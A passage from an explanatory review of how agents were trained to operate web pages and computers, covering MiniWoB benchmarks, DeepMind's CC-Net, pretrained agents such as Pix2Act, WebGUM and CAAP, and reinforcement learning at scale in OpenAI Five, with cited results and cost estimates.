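The method gave up a good deal of generality in return. The agent could only click page elements and type text copied from the instruction, which ruled out 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks. Some of the excluded tasks require solving algebra problems or working out the angle between two lines. Each new task needed its own demonstrations, and the workflow policy needed the instruction as labelled fields, such as "from: Bob, to: Alice". The neural policy could learn to follow ordinary sentences, but only if a workflow policy with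 access to the labelled fields found successful attempts for it to learn from. The agent never succeeded when a task required acting on every matching post in a social media feed, which could take up to 12 steps.

### Easier versions of the same form

In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a flight-booking form with fields for origin, destination and date. With more than 700 airports to choose from, the form allowed over 14 million different instructions. An agent gained 1 point for a correct booking, lost 1 point for a failed one, and lost another 0.1 for every action.

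Without enough help, the agent learned to press the submit button immediately, since it was going to fail anyway and failing quickly kept the total penalty lowest. When the researchers removed the penalty for each action, or the penalty for failing, the agent either kept submitting immediately or clicked at random until it ran out of steps.

Gur and colleagues tried two curricula, or training schedules that start with easier versions of a task. In the first, an "oracle", a program given the correct actions, fills in part of the form before the agent starts. The probability that it fills in any given element starts at around 0.85 and falls to zero. On a form with three fields, a probability of 0.85 means that the agent only has to press submit in 61% of episodes, and in another 33% it has one field left to fill in. In the second curriculum, the form starts empty, but the agent has to fill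 in only one field at first, then more.

A third kind of help was partial credit. After each action, the software compared the form with the correct final version and rewarded any increase in the number of matching elements, so entering the right date earned credit for a third of the task. As a result, the difficulties of the task's parts added up instead of multiplying.

The agent never completed the form with partial credit or a curriculum alone. It also needed what the researchers called shallow encoding, a set of hand-designed signals for how closely the words in the instruction matched the words on the page. With these signals and only the sparse reward, it still never completed the form. Adding either curriculum to the signals raised success above 90%, and adding partial credit instead raised it to 100%.

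This is the closest thing from the period to a test of Karpathy's diagnosis, and it supports both parts. More frequent rewards didn't help a network that couldn't match "LON" in the instruction to "LON" in a menu, and supplying that match didn't help while rewards stayed rare. But the experiment covered only one small form and one small network, and it doesn't rule out that a longer run with partial credit would eventually have taught the network to match words by itself.

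The oracle is the obvious weakness, because anyone who has a program that fills in the form correctly has little need for an agent. Partial credit has a similar drawback, since the software must be given a description of the finished page.

Gur and colleagues avoided the need for an oracle. They had a crude program fill in the form at random, then used a separate network to infer which instruction the result would have satisfied. For example, a form filled in with "WTK to LON, 21 October" correctly answers a request for that flight. The network recovered the whole instruction 96% of the time, and agents trained on these generated tasks reached 99% on the real ones. The method still needs a list of airports and a program that can operate every type of field, so it suits forms much better than open-ended browsing.

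Learning without human demonstrations was also slower. On a task with a circular menu, Liu and colleagues' agent reached 52% success after 13,000 steps. Gur and colleagues' agent, which used no demonstrations, took 31,000 steps to reach 52% and went on to reach 100% at 175,000 steps.

### Choosing elements instead of positions

*DOM-Q-NET* (Jia, Kiros and Ba, 2019) relied on a better design of the actions and the network, without demonstrations or a curriculum. At each step, the agent chooses an element of the page, a word from the instruction, and whether to click or type. It learns by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward from each action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

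A page in their tests could have up to 60 elements and an instruction up to 18 words, which makes over 1,000 combinations. The network scores the three choices separately and adds the scores, so it produces only 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 numbers.

This doesn't make random success much more likely on the largest pages. A random choice there is the right click 1 time in 120. It puts the right word in the right box 1 time in 2,160, which is worse than the 1 in 300 of the button example. The odds are much better on small pages, where the right click among ten elements comes up 1 time in 20. The agent also stored past steps and trained on them repeatedly, so one lucky episode could contribute to many updates. Its network represented the page as a tree of related elements, so what it learned about one checkbox carried over to others.

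The agent succeeded 100% of the time on most of the tasks that Liu and colleagues selected, including a date picker that earlier agents failed to learn even with demonstrations. It learned the easy tasks within 5,000 steps and the medium ones within 50,000, while the World of Bits agent had up to a million. The steps aren't equivalent, because the older agent spent many of them moving the mouse, but the newer agent clearly didn't succeed by practicing more.

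Jia and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's earlier hope that training on varied tasks would help. One agent learned nine tasks together in about 63,000 steps, about half the 127,000 that nine separate agents needed in total. But these tasks all used small pages with the same few kinds of element, so they were much less varied than the mixture of games and browser tasks in Universe.

The agent could not drag, scroll or use a page whose DOM was unavailable. It also never fully learned the email task that Liu and colleagues had nearly solved with demonstrations. Jia and colleagues attributed this failure to the lack of a simple version of the task to generalise from, and a curriculum supplies such versions. Like the other two agents, it could type only text taken from its instruction. If the instruction asked for a flight to Rome and the form accepted only airport codes, the agent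 could not have entered "FCO".

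## DeepMind's CC-Net, 2022: the 2017 recipe with far more demonstrations

After World of Bits, most researchers gave up on the plain recipe of cloning plus RL with a mouse and keyboard. They gave their agents easier actions, such as clicking a chosen page element, or easier versions of the task. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) went back to the plain recipe. The DeepMind team wanted a method that could in principle work for anything a person does on a computer. They also noticed that Shi and colleagues had used only 17 hours of demonstrations. Language models had kept improving as their training sets grew, so it seemed worth testing whether that had been too little data.

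DeepMind's CC-Net matched the average human score on 104 MiniWoB++ tasks. DeepMind concluded that "the primary missing factor" in earlier work was the size of the demonstration set. CC-Net was not pretrained on outside text or images, so it is the best evidence that the 2017 method needed more demonstrations rather than a language model.

### The demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues paid 77 crowdworkers by the hour to do the tasks, and collected about 2.4 million demonstrations totaling 6,300 hours. That is about 370 times as many hours as in 2017 (they round this to 400). The average demonstration lasts nine and a half seconds, and there are about 23,000 per task, which makes 61 hours per task, compared with ten minutes in 2017.

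DeepMind removed the roughly 5% of demonstrations that scored below 0.5. It also cut steps in which the person did nothing, up to ten in a row, and found that this gave the best results.

### The network

CC-Net received a 165-by-220-pixel picture of the page, along with the instruction and the DOM as text. Four ResNet blocks (convolutional layers with shortcuts that carry each block's input past it) reduced the picture to a grid of 14 by 11 cells. An eight-layer transformer then compared these 154 cells with the pieces of text, so the network could connect a word in the instruction with a field on the page. The transformer's output went into a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

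The network learned its vocabulary of only 370 words from scratch. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation, assigned every other word to one of 1,000 spare slots. "Oslo" in the instruction and "Oslo" on the page always land in the same slot, so the network can learn to match them without having learned what the word means. World of Bits had needed a hand-written program to match words. Hashing suits small pages with few words, but if the agent had to handle 100,000 different words, about 100 would share each slot and the network couldn't distinguish them.

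The actions were harder than in 2017 in some ways. The agent could put the cursor in 51 × 51 = 2,601 positions instead of 400, and it had to move the cursor and click in separate steps. It could also scroll, double-click and press individual keys. But as in 2017, the environment supplied the strings that a task required, and the agent could type a whole string with one action.

### Copying and practising at once

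World of Bits cloned the demonstrations first and then switched to RL. CC-Net did both from the start, with equal weight:

total loss = RL loss + cloning loss

The cloning term keeps the policy close enough to human behaviour that some attempts succeed. The RL term reinforces those successes and trains the agent on unusual pages that it reaches only by making mistakes. The change of order probably doesn't explain the improvement over 2017, since Humphreys and colleagues had early evidence that cloning first would have been more efficient.

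CC-Net also practised far more than the World of Bits agents. The training runs that compared different amounts of data lasted 2 billion frames each, or about 19 million per task, while World of Bits stopped at 1 million steps. That is 19 times as many steps if the older limit applied to each task separately, or 2,000 times as many if it covered all the tasks together. At about two frames a second, 2 billion frames would take around 32 years in a single browser.

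### Results

The table gives scores out of 100 for a few tasks. The bottom row averages the scores that Humphreys and colleagues list for each task.

| Task | People | CC-Net | CC-Net, cloning alone | World of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Handle a message in an inbox | 96 | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| Log in | 96 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Book a flight | 87 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
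| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 62 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Delete a file in a Unix terminal | 88 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 93.5 | 93.5 | 30.5 | 34.1 (79 tasks) |

The flight form shows that the agent did more than memorize answers. The researchers counted over 1.9 billion possible versions of the form, and the agent trained on only about 23,000 demonstrations per task.

The agent and people had equal averages, but their scores on some tasks differed widely. The agent failed completely at the button sequence because it saw the screen only twice a second and often missed one of the flashes it had to remember. Nobody worked out why it failed at the terminal task. On a task with moving objects, the agent scored 88 and people scored 18, probably because the crowdworkers' connections were too slow.

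The scores for cloning alone are the most surprising. On the 79 tasks that both teams covered, cloning from the full 2022 dataset averaged 32.9, slightly below the 34.1 of World of Bits, which also used RL. Humphreys and colleagues had to read some of the older scores off charts, so the small difference is not meaningful. Still, cloning alone did not produce a good agent, even with 370 times as many demonstrations as World of Bits had.

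Cloning did well on tasks that take one or two clicks but scored almost nothing on logins and forms, where several steps all have to be right. Typing may have made this worse, because people had no action that entered a whole string at once. A policy that only copied them probably had to reproduce long runs of key presses or mouse movements, while RL could discover the action that enters a whole string.

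RL alone also fell far short of RL combined with demonstrations. This is relevant to what 100,000 times the compute would have done in 2017, because CC-Net's RL had a better network and at least 19 times as much practice as World of Bits, but didn't come close to human level without demonstrations.

### More demonstrations, higher scores

Humphreys and colleagues trained the same network on different fractions of the demonstrations, for 2 billion frames each time. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the agent quickly overfitted and did no better than with RL alone. The score kept rising as they added data, up to the full set.

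The 2017 work had no controlled comparison like this. World of Bits's 17 hours of demonstrations would be about 1/370 of the full set, near the bottom of the curve. So the better network, better software and longer practice would probably not have been enough with that little data.

The curve may exaggerate how many demonstrations the tasks require, for two reasons. First, when the researchers reduced the dataset, they also reduced the weight of the cloning loss, in proportion to the square root of the fraction of data that remained. With a thousandth of the data, the cloning loss had about 3% of its usual weight. They did this to slow overfitting, but it means the curve reflects both changes. Second, they say that another method, such as holding the policy close to one already trained by cloning, might get more out of a small dataset.

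The other weakness is that DeepMind could run each condition only once. RL results can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. A gap of 60 points is too large to be due to luck, but the exact shape of the curve isn't reliable.

### What happened without the DOM

When the researchers removed the DOM and left the agent with only the picture, its score fell by 75%, to around 23, which is below the World of Bits average. Despite millions of demonstrations and billions of frames of practice, the agent apparently never learned to read a page from its pixels well enough to use it. This supports Karpathy's point about missing representations. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) later reused many of the same demonstrations to train a pretrained network on pixels alone.

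Removing the picture and keeping the DOM reduced performance much less, even on tasks about shapes and angles. In MiniWoB++, the DOM lists the lines and shapes in a drawing as separate elements, so the agent could get the geometry without the picture. Most real software doesn't provide such a well-organized list of what is on the screen.

The strings supplied for typing mattered less. Without them, the agent highlighted the text in the instruction and dragged it into the box, a habit it copied from the crowdworkers. It remained surprisingly effective, though this method works only if the required text is already on the screen.

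Humphreys and colleagues also tried the element-level actions of 2018 and 2019, and the agent did worse with them. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older approach, because the people giving the demonstrations had used a mouse and keyboard. Many of their actions had no element-level equivalent and were ignored in training.

### One agent for all the tasks

CC-Net was a single agent trained on all 104 tasks. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a separate agent on each task. Given the same number of frames of a task, the agent trained on all the tasks learned much faster, evidently because it could use what it had learned about buttons, menus and text boxes in the other 103.

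Jia and colleagues had found the same with nine tasks, and OpenAI had hoped for the same from Universe. But the MiniWoB++ pages share a size, a style and a small vocabulary, and many are variants of each other. Five involve choosing tabs, for example. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could handle a kind of page it had never practised on.

### Whether demonstrations were the missing factor

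Removing the demonstrations, the RL or the DOM ruined the agent's performance, so it is hard to call any one of them primary. If Humphreys and colleagues had started with 6,300 hours of demonstrations and no RL, they could have written that RL was the missing factor.

The claim makes more sense as a description of what other researchers lacked in 2022. They already had RL and, from 2018, networks that worked directly with the DOM. Liu and colleagues' version of cloning plus RL, which used the DOM and could click page elements, scored 99 on the login task with far fewer demonstrations than CC-Net. But it scored 43 on the inbox task and 0 on the flight form, where CC-Net scored 100 and 87. A better view of the page seems to have been enough for easy forms, but the harder ones needed either more demonstrations or one of the workarounds.

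Nobody trained the 2017 network on the 2022 demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would have been possible in 2017. Humphreys and colleagues also wrote a new browser environment in C++. Its delays were low enough for people to control the mouse accurately, and it supported dragging, which the standard MiniWoB++ software handled badly. They also used a newer RL algorithm, V-MPO, which dates from 2019.

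Even so, CC-Net counts against the view that the language model had to come first. It used the same two training methods as the first agents and reached human level without a language model, on the pages where those agents had failed. It is still unclear whether anyone could have extended the approach beyond those pages.

### What the same effort would cost on the open web

The estimate in this table is the author's own. It assumes 23,000 demonstrations of each task, as for CC-Net, and labour at about $9 an hour. The wage comes from *OpenCUA* (2025), which collected 22,000 demonstrations of real computer tasks for about $20,000, at roughly ten demonstrations an hour.

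| Kind of task | Time per demonstration | Hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ page | 9.5 seconds | 61 | $550 |
| Everyday computer task, as in *OpenCUA* | 6 minutes | 2,300 | $21,000 |
| Task with professional annotation and checks | 60–90 minutes | 23,000–34,500 | $210,000–$310,000 |
| Long office workflow | 1.6 hours | 37,000 | $335,000 |

The third row uses annotators' time for *CUA-Suite* (2026), including quality checks, and the last row uses the median human time in *OSWorld 2.0*. *AgentSynth* (2025) assumes wages of $2 to $25 an hour for this kind of work. The lowest wage would divide every figure by 4.5, and the highest would multiply it by 2.8.

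If the open web contains 10,000 kinds of everyday task, which is only a guess, covering them all this way would cost about $210 million and take 23 million hours of work. A large AI company could pay that in 2026. Covering long workflows would cost over $3 billion and occupy about 180,000 people for a year.

Transfer between tasks should reduce these numbers, and *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how much. The team collected 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps and fine-tuned a pretrained language model on them. With nearly all of this data, the model chose the right action about 71% of the time on tasks like those in training. If errors are independent, it would complete a five-step task 18% of the time, and it would need 99% accuracy at each step to complete 95% of such tasks.

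Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data. Extending that trend, Li and colleagues estimated that 99% accuracy would take 2 million demonstrations for familiar kinds of task and 150 million for unfamiliar apps and tasks. At *OpenCUA*'s price of 91 cents each, that is about $1.8 million and $136 million. The estimate for unfamiliar apps and tasks may well be too low, because it relies on a gain of about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the model gained only 7 points on unfamiliar tasks between 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. However, the calculation also assumes that an agent can't correct its mistakes, which could make the estimates too high. A network like CC-Net would presumably need more demonstrations, because this model had already learned English.

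Another obstacle, besides demonstrations, is that CC-Net practised with automatic rewards and repeatable pages, which real websites lack. Writing the tasks and checks by hand takes comparatively little work. *AgentSynth* puts the labour for the original OSWorld at about 4.4 hours per task. Long tasks are a bigger problem. CC-Net's RL discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so a reward 50 steps away counted for only half a percent of its value. ThatMuch discounting works for a nine-second task, but a 250-step workflow would need far less, which makes it harder to work out which actions led to the reward.

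A cheaper way to get demonstrations is to take them from existing video. In February 2026, Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* described FDM-1, an agent that learned this way. The company first trained a model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings to infer what a person had pressed or clicked. If a "K" appears in a text box, for instance, somebody probably pressed the K key. The company then used this model to label 11 million hours of screen video, about 1,700 times the length of CC-Net's demonstrations, and trained FDM-1 on part of that video to predict the next action.

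FDM-1 is the closest thing to CC-Net's approach at internet scale because it did not start from a language model. But its training also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to teach it language, so it isn't a test of demonstrations alone. Standard Intelligence reported steady improvement with scale on its own tests, whose results can't be compared directly with CC-Net's. The automatically labelled video worked better than the contractors' recordings for mouse control and operating interfaces. The agent learned typing and understanding words more slowly from the video than from the recordings, which the company put down to errors in the labels.

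## Pretrained models on the same browser tasks, 2022–2024

CC-Net never learned to read a page well from pixels alone. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams used the same MiniWoB++ pages but started with networks already trained on web pages or text. Comparing their agents with CC-Net gives an idea of how much pretraining helped. MiniWoB++ is now mainly of historical interest, because agents passed the human average in 2023 and newer benchmarks use real websites and desktops.

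### Learning to read a page from its picture

The cleanest test is Pix2Act, which Shaw and colleagues built at Google in 2023. They used CC-Net's demonstrations, but their agent received only a screenshot with the instruction drawn at the top. It output a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at one of 32 × 32 positions.

Pix2Act started from a transformer with 282 million parameters that turns screenshots into simplified HTML, the code that defines a web page. In *Pix2Struct*, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022) pretrained it on 80 million screenshots. They reduced each page's HTML to the visible text and image descriptions. They then covered half of the text in part of the screenshot and trained the network to write out all the text in that part.

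The network learns to read from the text left visible, and it has to predict the covered text from context. If the word "Depart" is hidden next to a calendar on a flight-booking page, the network has to infer that a departure date belongs there. This training taught the network about web pages but not how to use them, because none of the screenshots shows anyone clicking or typing.

Shaw and colleagues then fine-tuned the network by behavioural cloning on 59 MiniWoB++ tasks. They started with 1.3 million demonstrations and trained on about 890,000, after removing failures and recordings they couldn't convert to their action format and setting aside a tenth to check progress. For comparison, they also trained the same network from random weights on the same demonstrations.

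| Test | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++, 59 tasks | 17.1 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 1.1 | 46.7 |
| Nine MiniWoB++ tasks, with demonstrations | 11.0 | 65.5 |
| The same nine tasks, without demonstrations | 7.6 | 28.3 |

WebShop is a simulated shop with over a million real Amazon products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a written request. It has only 1,012 training demonstrations, and the network with random weights learned almost nothing from them.

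The last row shows results on tasks the agent had never practised, a test that Humphreys and colleagues had not run with CC-Net. Pretraining helped a lot, but the new tasks were not very different from the training tasks. Shaw and colleagues chose ones that used familiar elements, and some were harder versions of tasks in the training set, such as a page with more checkboxes.

The score of 17.1 probably understates what is possible without pretraining. CC-Net scored 38.7 on the same 59 tasks with cloning alone, though it also had access to the DOM. Its convolutional layers have a built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image are related, which a plain transformer has to learn.

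The score of 66.5 is probably too low as well, because fonts and positions in the test pages differed slightly from those in the demonstrations. The pretrained agent scored 100 on a long list of checkboxes, but only 32 on clicking a plain button and 12 on closing a dialog box. It seems unlikely that a network able to read the list would fail to recognize a button, so the page differences probably lowered those two scores.

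Shaw and colleagues also left out 45 of the 104 tasks, mostly because their software couldn't scroll, show moving elements, or drag text into a box as the crowdworkers had done. The omitted tasks included the login page and the flight form, so Pix2Act's high scores don't cover the form that earlier agents failed on.

### Searching for better demonstrations

With cloning alone, Pix2Act scored well below people, who averaged 94.3 on these tasks. Shaw and colleagues closed the gap with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out sequences of actions before committing to one. The search is possible because a MiniWoB++ page responds the same way every time, so the software can reset it and try other actions.

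For each page, the policy proposes its eight most probable actions. The search runs up to 16 rounds, and in each round it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 0.1 × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

where s is the state of the page, Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, p(a | s) is the probability the policy gives it, N(s) is the number of visits to the page, and n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The first term favours actions that have worked. The second favours actions that the policy thinks likely but the search has rarely tried.

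When a round reaches a new page, the search estimates how promising the page is. Nine-tenths of the estimate comes from running the policy for up to 20 more steps and checking the reward, and one-tenth comes from a second network trained to predict future reward. After the last round, the agent takes the action that the search tried most often.

On 12 difficult tasks, the search raised the score from 28.8 to 78.3 without any change to the policy. It works because the right action is often among the policy's first eight choices even when it isn't the first. Three steps with eight candidates each give 512 possible sequences, whereas the blind clicker of 2017 needed about 27 million tries to press three buttons.

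Shaw and colleagues then trained the policy to copy the successful searches. The improved policy guided a better search, which supplied more demonstrations for a second round of training.

| | After human demonstrations | After one round of search | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.5 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Policy with search | 91.7 | 98.4 | not tested |

The two rounds produced 826,000 episodes, but this count greatly understates how much the agent practiced, since it tried out many actions for each one it took. The final policy needed no search at test time and practically matched CC-Net, which scored 96.3 on the same tasks with the DOM. If losing the DOM cut CC-Net's score by the same 75% as on the full set, CC-Net would have scored about 24 on these tasks.

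This makes it hard to attribute that gap to a lack of practice, since CC-Net had practised for billions of frames. However, nobody ran the tree search from random weights, so the experiment shows what pretraining adds to cloning and what search adds after pretraining, but not what search adds without pretraining. OpenAI did compare RL with and without pretraining in the video game Minecraft.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

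A second line of work gave a language model the page's HTML as text instead of a picture of the page. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned several Google models this way. The model wrote each action as text that named an element by its number, such as "click element 6", so it didn't have to aim a cursor.

They used only about 12,000 human demonstrations, which Liu and colleagues had published in 2018, and trained each network both with and without pretraining.

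| Network | Parameters | Success with random weights | Success with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 800 million | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| LaMDA | 1 billion | 15.6% | 48.8% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 11.1% | 51.8% |

The largest network did worst without pretraining and best with it. With so few demonstrations, a bigger network alone would probably not have helped OpenAI in 2017 either. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result outside web tasks. On a fixed amount of data, networks trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving, but more slowly.

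Part of the gap arose because the networks without pretraining often wrote actions in a broken format, for example with a word where the element's number should be. World of Bits and CC-Net chose from fixed menus of actions, so they couldn't make this mistake. Gur and colleagues found that the networks without pretraining did about as well as the pretrained ones on pages that needed only simple text matching.

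T5's pretraining text contained no HTML or other code, so the pretraining mostly contributed knowledge of ordinary written language. Later work did better by adapting the pretraining to web pages. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) introduced HTML-T5, a model with pretraining designed for HTML. After fine-tuning on the same 12,000 demonstrations, HTML-T5 reached 67.1% on the 56 tasks, compared with 48.4% for the older T5.

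### More demonstrations or a better starting model

In *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave their agent, WebGUM, both HTML and screenshots. They started from Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow written instructions and reason in steps. WebGUM also picked elements by number.

Most of its demonstrations came from an already fine-tuned language model. The team ran this model up to 10,000 times on each task and kept the successful attempts, which gave them 347,000 demonstrations without paying crowdworkers. They then varied the size of the dataset and the starting model.

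| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 to 347,000 demonstrations, small model, HTML only | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| 2,800 to 347,000 demonstrations, small model, HTML and screenshots | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| 220 million to 11 billion parameters, HTML only | 57.2% | 79.0% |
| T5 to Flan-T5, both with 3 billion parameters, HTML only | 49.8% | 75.5% |
| 54,000 more demonstrations for weak tasks, 3 billion parameters, HTML and screenshots | 80.3% | 94.2% |

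In tests by Furuta and colleagues, a pretrained model 50 times larger scored 22 points higher, while 124 times as many demonstrations added only 1.5 points with HTML and 5 with screenshots. They trained each model only once, so a difference of a point or two may be luck, but the gap between 22 and 1.5 is much larger than that.

The last row shows that demonstrations do matter. A model can't demonstrate a task it always fails, and the 347,000 demonstrations included none for entering a time or choosing items from a scrolling list. Another 54,000, from a different, prompted model, covered such tasks. They made the dataset only 16% larger but apparently added 14 points. CC-Net's demonstrations came from people, who could do nearly every task, so the 2022 and 2024 data curves measure different things.

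The benefit of more data also depended on the starting model. Going from the 12,000 human demonstrations to the 347,000 generated ones raised the 3-billion-parameter T5 from 48.4% to 49.8% and HTML-T5 from 67.1% to 85.6%.

WebGUM scored 94.2% without RL, slightly above the human average of 93.5%. It did much worse on Mind2Web, a set of about 2,000 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. After further training on that set, the 3-billion-parameter version predicted every action correctly in 8.5% of new tasks and in 3.2% of tasks on new kinds of website. Pretraining plus demonstrations was therefore enough for small synthetic pages but far from enough for real websites.

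### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

By 2023 some teams had stopped training their agents on web tasks. They described the page to a large language model, gave it a few examples in the prompt, and asked for the next action. Synapse, the strongest agent in WebGUM's comparison, scored 98.5% with about 100 demonstrations, but it received the page's HTML.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *CAAP*, used GPT-4 to do these browser tasks from screenshots. One network finds the buttons, boxes and other elements on the screen, and a fine-tuned Pix2Struct model describes each one in text. GPT-4 receives these descriptions with the task instruction, the actions so far and up to five demonstrations. It is prompted to review what has happened and plan before choosing an action. Separate software then turns its choice into mouse and keyboard actions.

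The agent succeeded 94.5% of the time on 73 tasks with 97 demonstrations, which one person recorded in about two hours. It still succeeded 84.5% of the time without demonstrations, so most of its success did not depend on them. On WebShop, it scored 62.3 with one demonstration, compared with 46.7 for Pix2Act with 1,012 demonstrations and 82.1 for people.

Besides providing the 97 demonstrations, people labelled the elements in 1,768 screenshots to train the screen-reading networks, which took two people ten hours. The human work totalled between 12 and 22 hours, depending on whether both worked the whole time, compared with 6,300 hours of demonstrations for CC-Net. Kim and colleagues also left out tasks that require recognising colours or have elements outside the visible screen. The code for MiniWoB++ had been public for years, so it may well have been in GPT-4's pretraining data.

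### How many demonstrations pretraining replaced

The table compares these agents with CC-Net. The ratio is the number of demonstrations CC-Net used divided by the number the pretrained agent used.

| Agent | Demonstrations | Score | CC-Net's score | Ratio | Other differences from CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Act | 1.3 million | 96.2 | 96.3 | About 1 | No DOM; tree search instead of RL; fewer tasks |
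| T5-3B | 12,000 | 48.4 | 32.0 (cloning alone) | About 200 | HTML; picks elements |
| WebGUM, small | 2,800 | 61.1 | 32.0 (cloning alone) | 860 | HTML; picks elements; demonstrations from a model |
| WebGUM, 3 billion parameters | 401,000 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 6 | As above; no RL |
| CAAP | 97 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 25,000 | Picks elements; labelled screenshots; fewer tasks; no RL |

The ratios range from 1 to 25,000, so there is no single rate at which pretraining replaces demonstrations. Pix2Act's ratio is 1 because Shaw and colleagues used pretraining to do without the DOM and kept the demonstrations. WebGUM's is 6 for a nearly perfect score and 860 for a score better than that of CC-Net's cloning. CAAP's falls to about 1,300 if each labelled screenshot counts as a demonstration.

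The ratios of 200, 860 and 25,000 cannot meaningfully be multiplied together, because all three start from the same 2.4 million CC-Net demonstrations. Each already includes the whole saving from pretraining, so their product, about 4 billion, counts that saving three times. WebGUM's 2,800 demonstrations also depended on earlier ones, because they came from models trained partly on other people's demonstrations.

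A proper exchange rate would compare the same network with and without pretraining, and measure how much more data the second needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and colleagues defined it this way. They found that when fine-tuning data is scarce, the amount of data that pretraining replaces follows a power law:

data replaced = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

The constants depend on the pretraining and on the task. If α were 0.5, ten times as many demonstrations would raise the amount of data that pretraining replaces only 3.2 times, so pretraining would replace about a third as much data per demonstration. A ratio that holds for 12,000 demonstrations would therefore be wrong for a million, even with the same network. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that the trade-off also varies by subject, with pretraining helping a great deal on mathematics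 papers but showing no such clear benefit on the house cat genome.

The closest such measurement on web pages comes from a simpler task in Gur and colleagues' work, labelling the purpose of a page element, such as "email" or "password". A pretrained T5-3B did better with 1,000 labelled examples than the same network trained from random weights did with about 30,000. Pretraining therefore reduced the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of at least 30, with the architecture, input and task held fixed. This ratio is much smaller than 25,000, but it is the most trustworthy of the ratios here. For agents that act, none of these studies found how many demonstrations a network trained from random weights needs to catch up.

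### Whether pretraining is just scale in another place

One objection is that these studies don't separate pretraining from scale. Pix2Act needed no extra demonstrations, but it started from a network already trained on 80 million screenshots. On this view, the studies moved the computation to an earlier stage, and Chu's explanation for agents' progress is right after all.

Lee and colleagues pretrained their model for 270,000 steps with 2,048 screenshots per step, or about 553 million examples counting repeats. The cloning stage of Pix2Act ran for 26,000 steps with 512 examples per step, or about 13 million in total, and divided each picture into a quarter as many patches. Pretraining therefore processed about 170 times as many patches and took at least 170 times as much compute. By the rule of thumb for transformers, pretraining took at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

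So the comparison between 17.1 and 66.5 is between models trained with unequal compute. Shaw and colleagues didn't report training the randomly initialized network for 170 times as long, or on 170 times as many demonstrations. More passes over the same 890,000 demonstrations would probably have led to overfitting. More demonstrations might have worked, but 170 times as many would be about 150 million, which would have taken people about 400,000 hours to record at CC-Net's pace of 9.5 seconds each.

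The screenshots required almost no human work, because the HTML that serves as the answer comes with every web page. This is the main reason it matters which training method gets the additional data and compute. Neither cloning nor RL can learn from a page on which nobody acts, so OpenAI could not have used these 80 million pages with the 2017 method, however many chips it had. It would first have needed a new training task, such as predicting hidden text.

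Pretraining can also be reused for new purposes, unlike most demonstrations. Kim and colleagues used the same Pix2Struct network as a screen reader for GPT-4, and Gur and colleagues used a T5 model that its developers had not trained with web agents in mind. CC-Net's 23,000 demonstrations of each task mostly helped with that task and closely related ones. The later agents did have greater scale, but mostly in data that the World of Bits method could not use.

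## Reinforcement learning with and without pretraining in video games

The browser experiments mostly compared cloning with and without pretraining. They don't show what happens when an agent starts from random weights and practises thousands of times longer than the World of Bits agent did. Researchers have tested this in video games, which keep score automatically and are easier than websites to run in many copies at once. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent started from random weights and beat the world champions, but a Minecraft agent that also started from random weights earned almost no reward.

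### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

OpenAI wrote after the match that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It had expected to need new algorithms for such long games, but the agent used PPO, the same method that had scored far below people in the *Sonic* contest. The agent lost to professional teams in August 2018, after about 10,000 years of simulated play, and beat the champions after about 45,000. OpenAI attributed the difference to eight times as much training compute.

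Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate covers only the updates to the weights. The team used about as many GPUs again to choose the agent's actions, as well as CPUs to run the games. A second run, which used the final code from the start, took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth as much, to reach a 98% win rate against the first agent.

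OpenAI Five practised 17 million times longer than the World of Bits agent, or 170,000 times longer if the 2017 limit applied to each of the 100 tasks separately. RL from a random start can work at that scale, but OpenAI Five also had several kinds of help that an agent learning to use a booking site wouldn't have.

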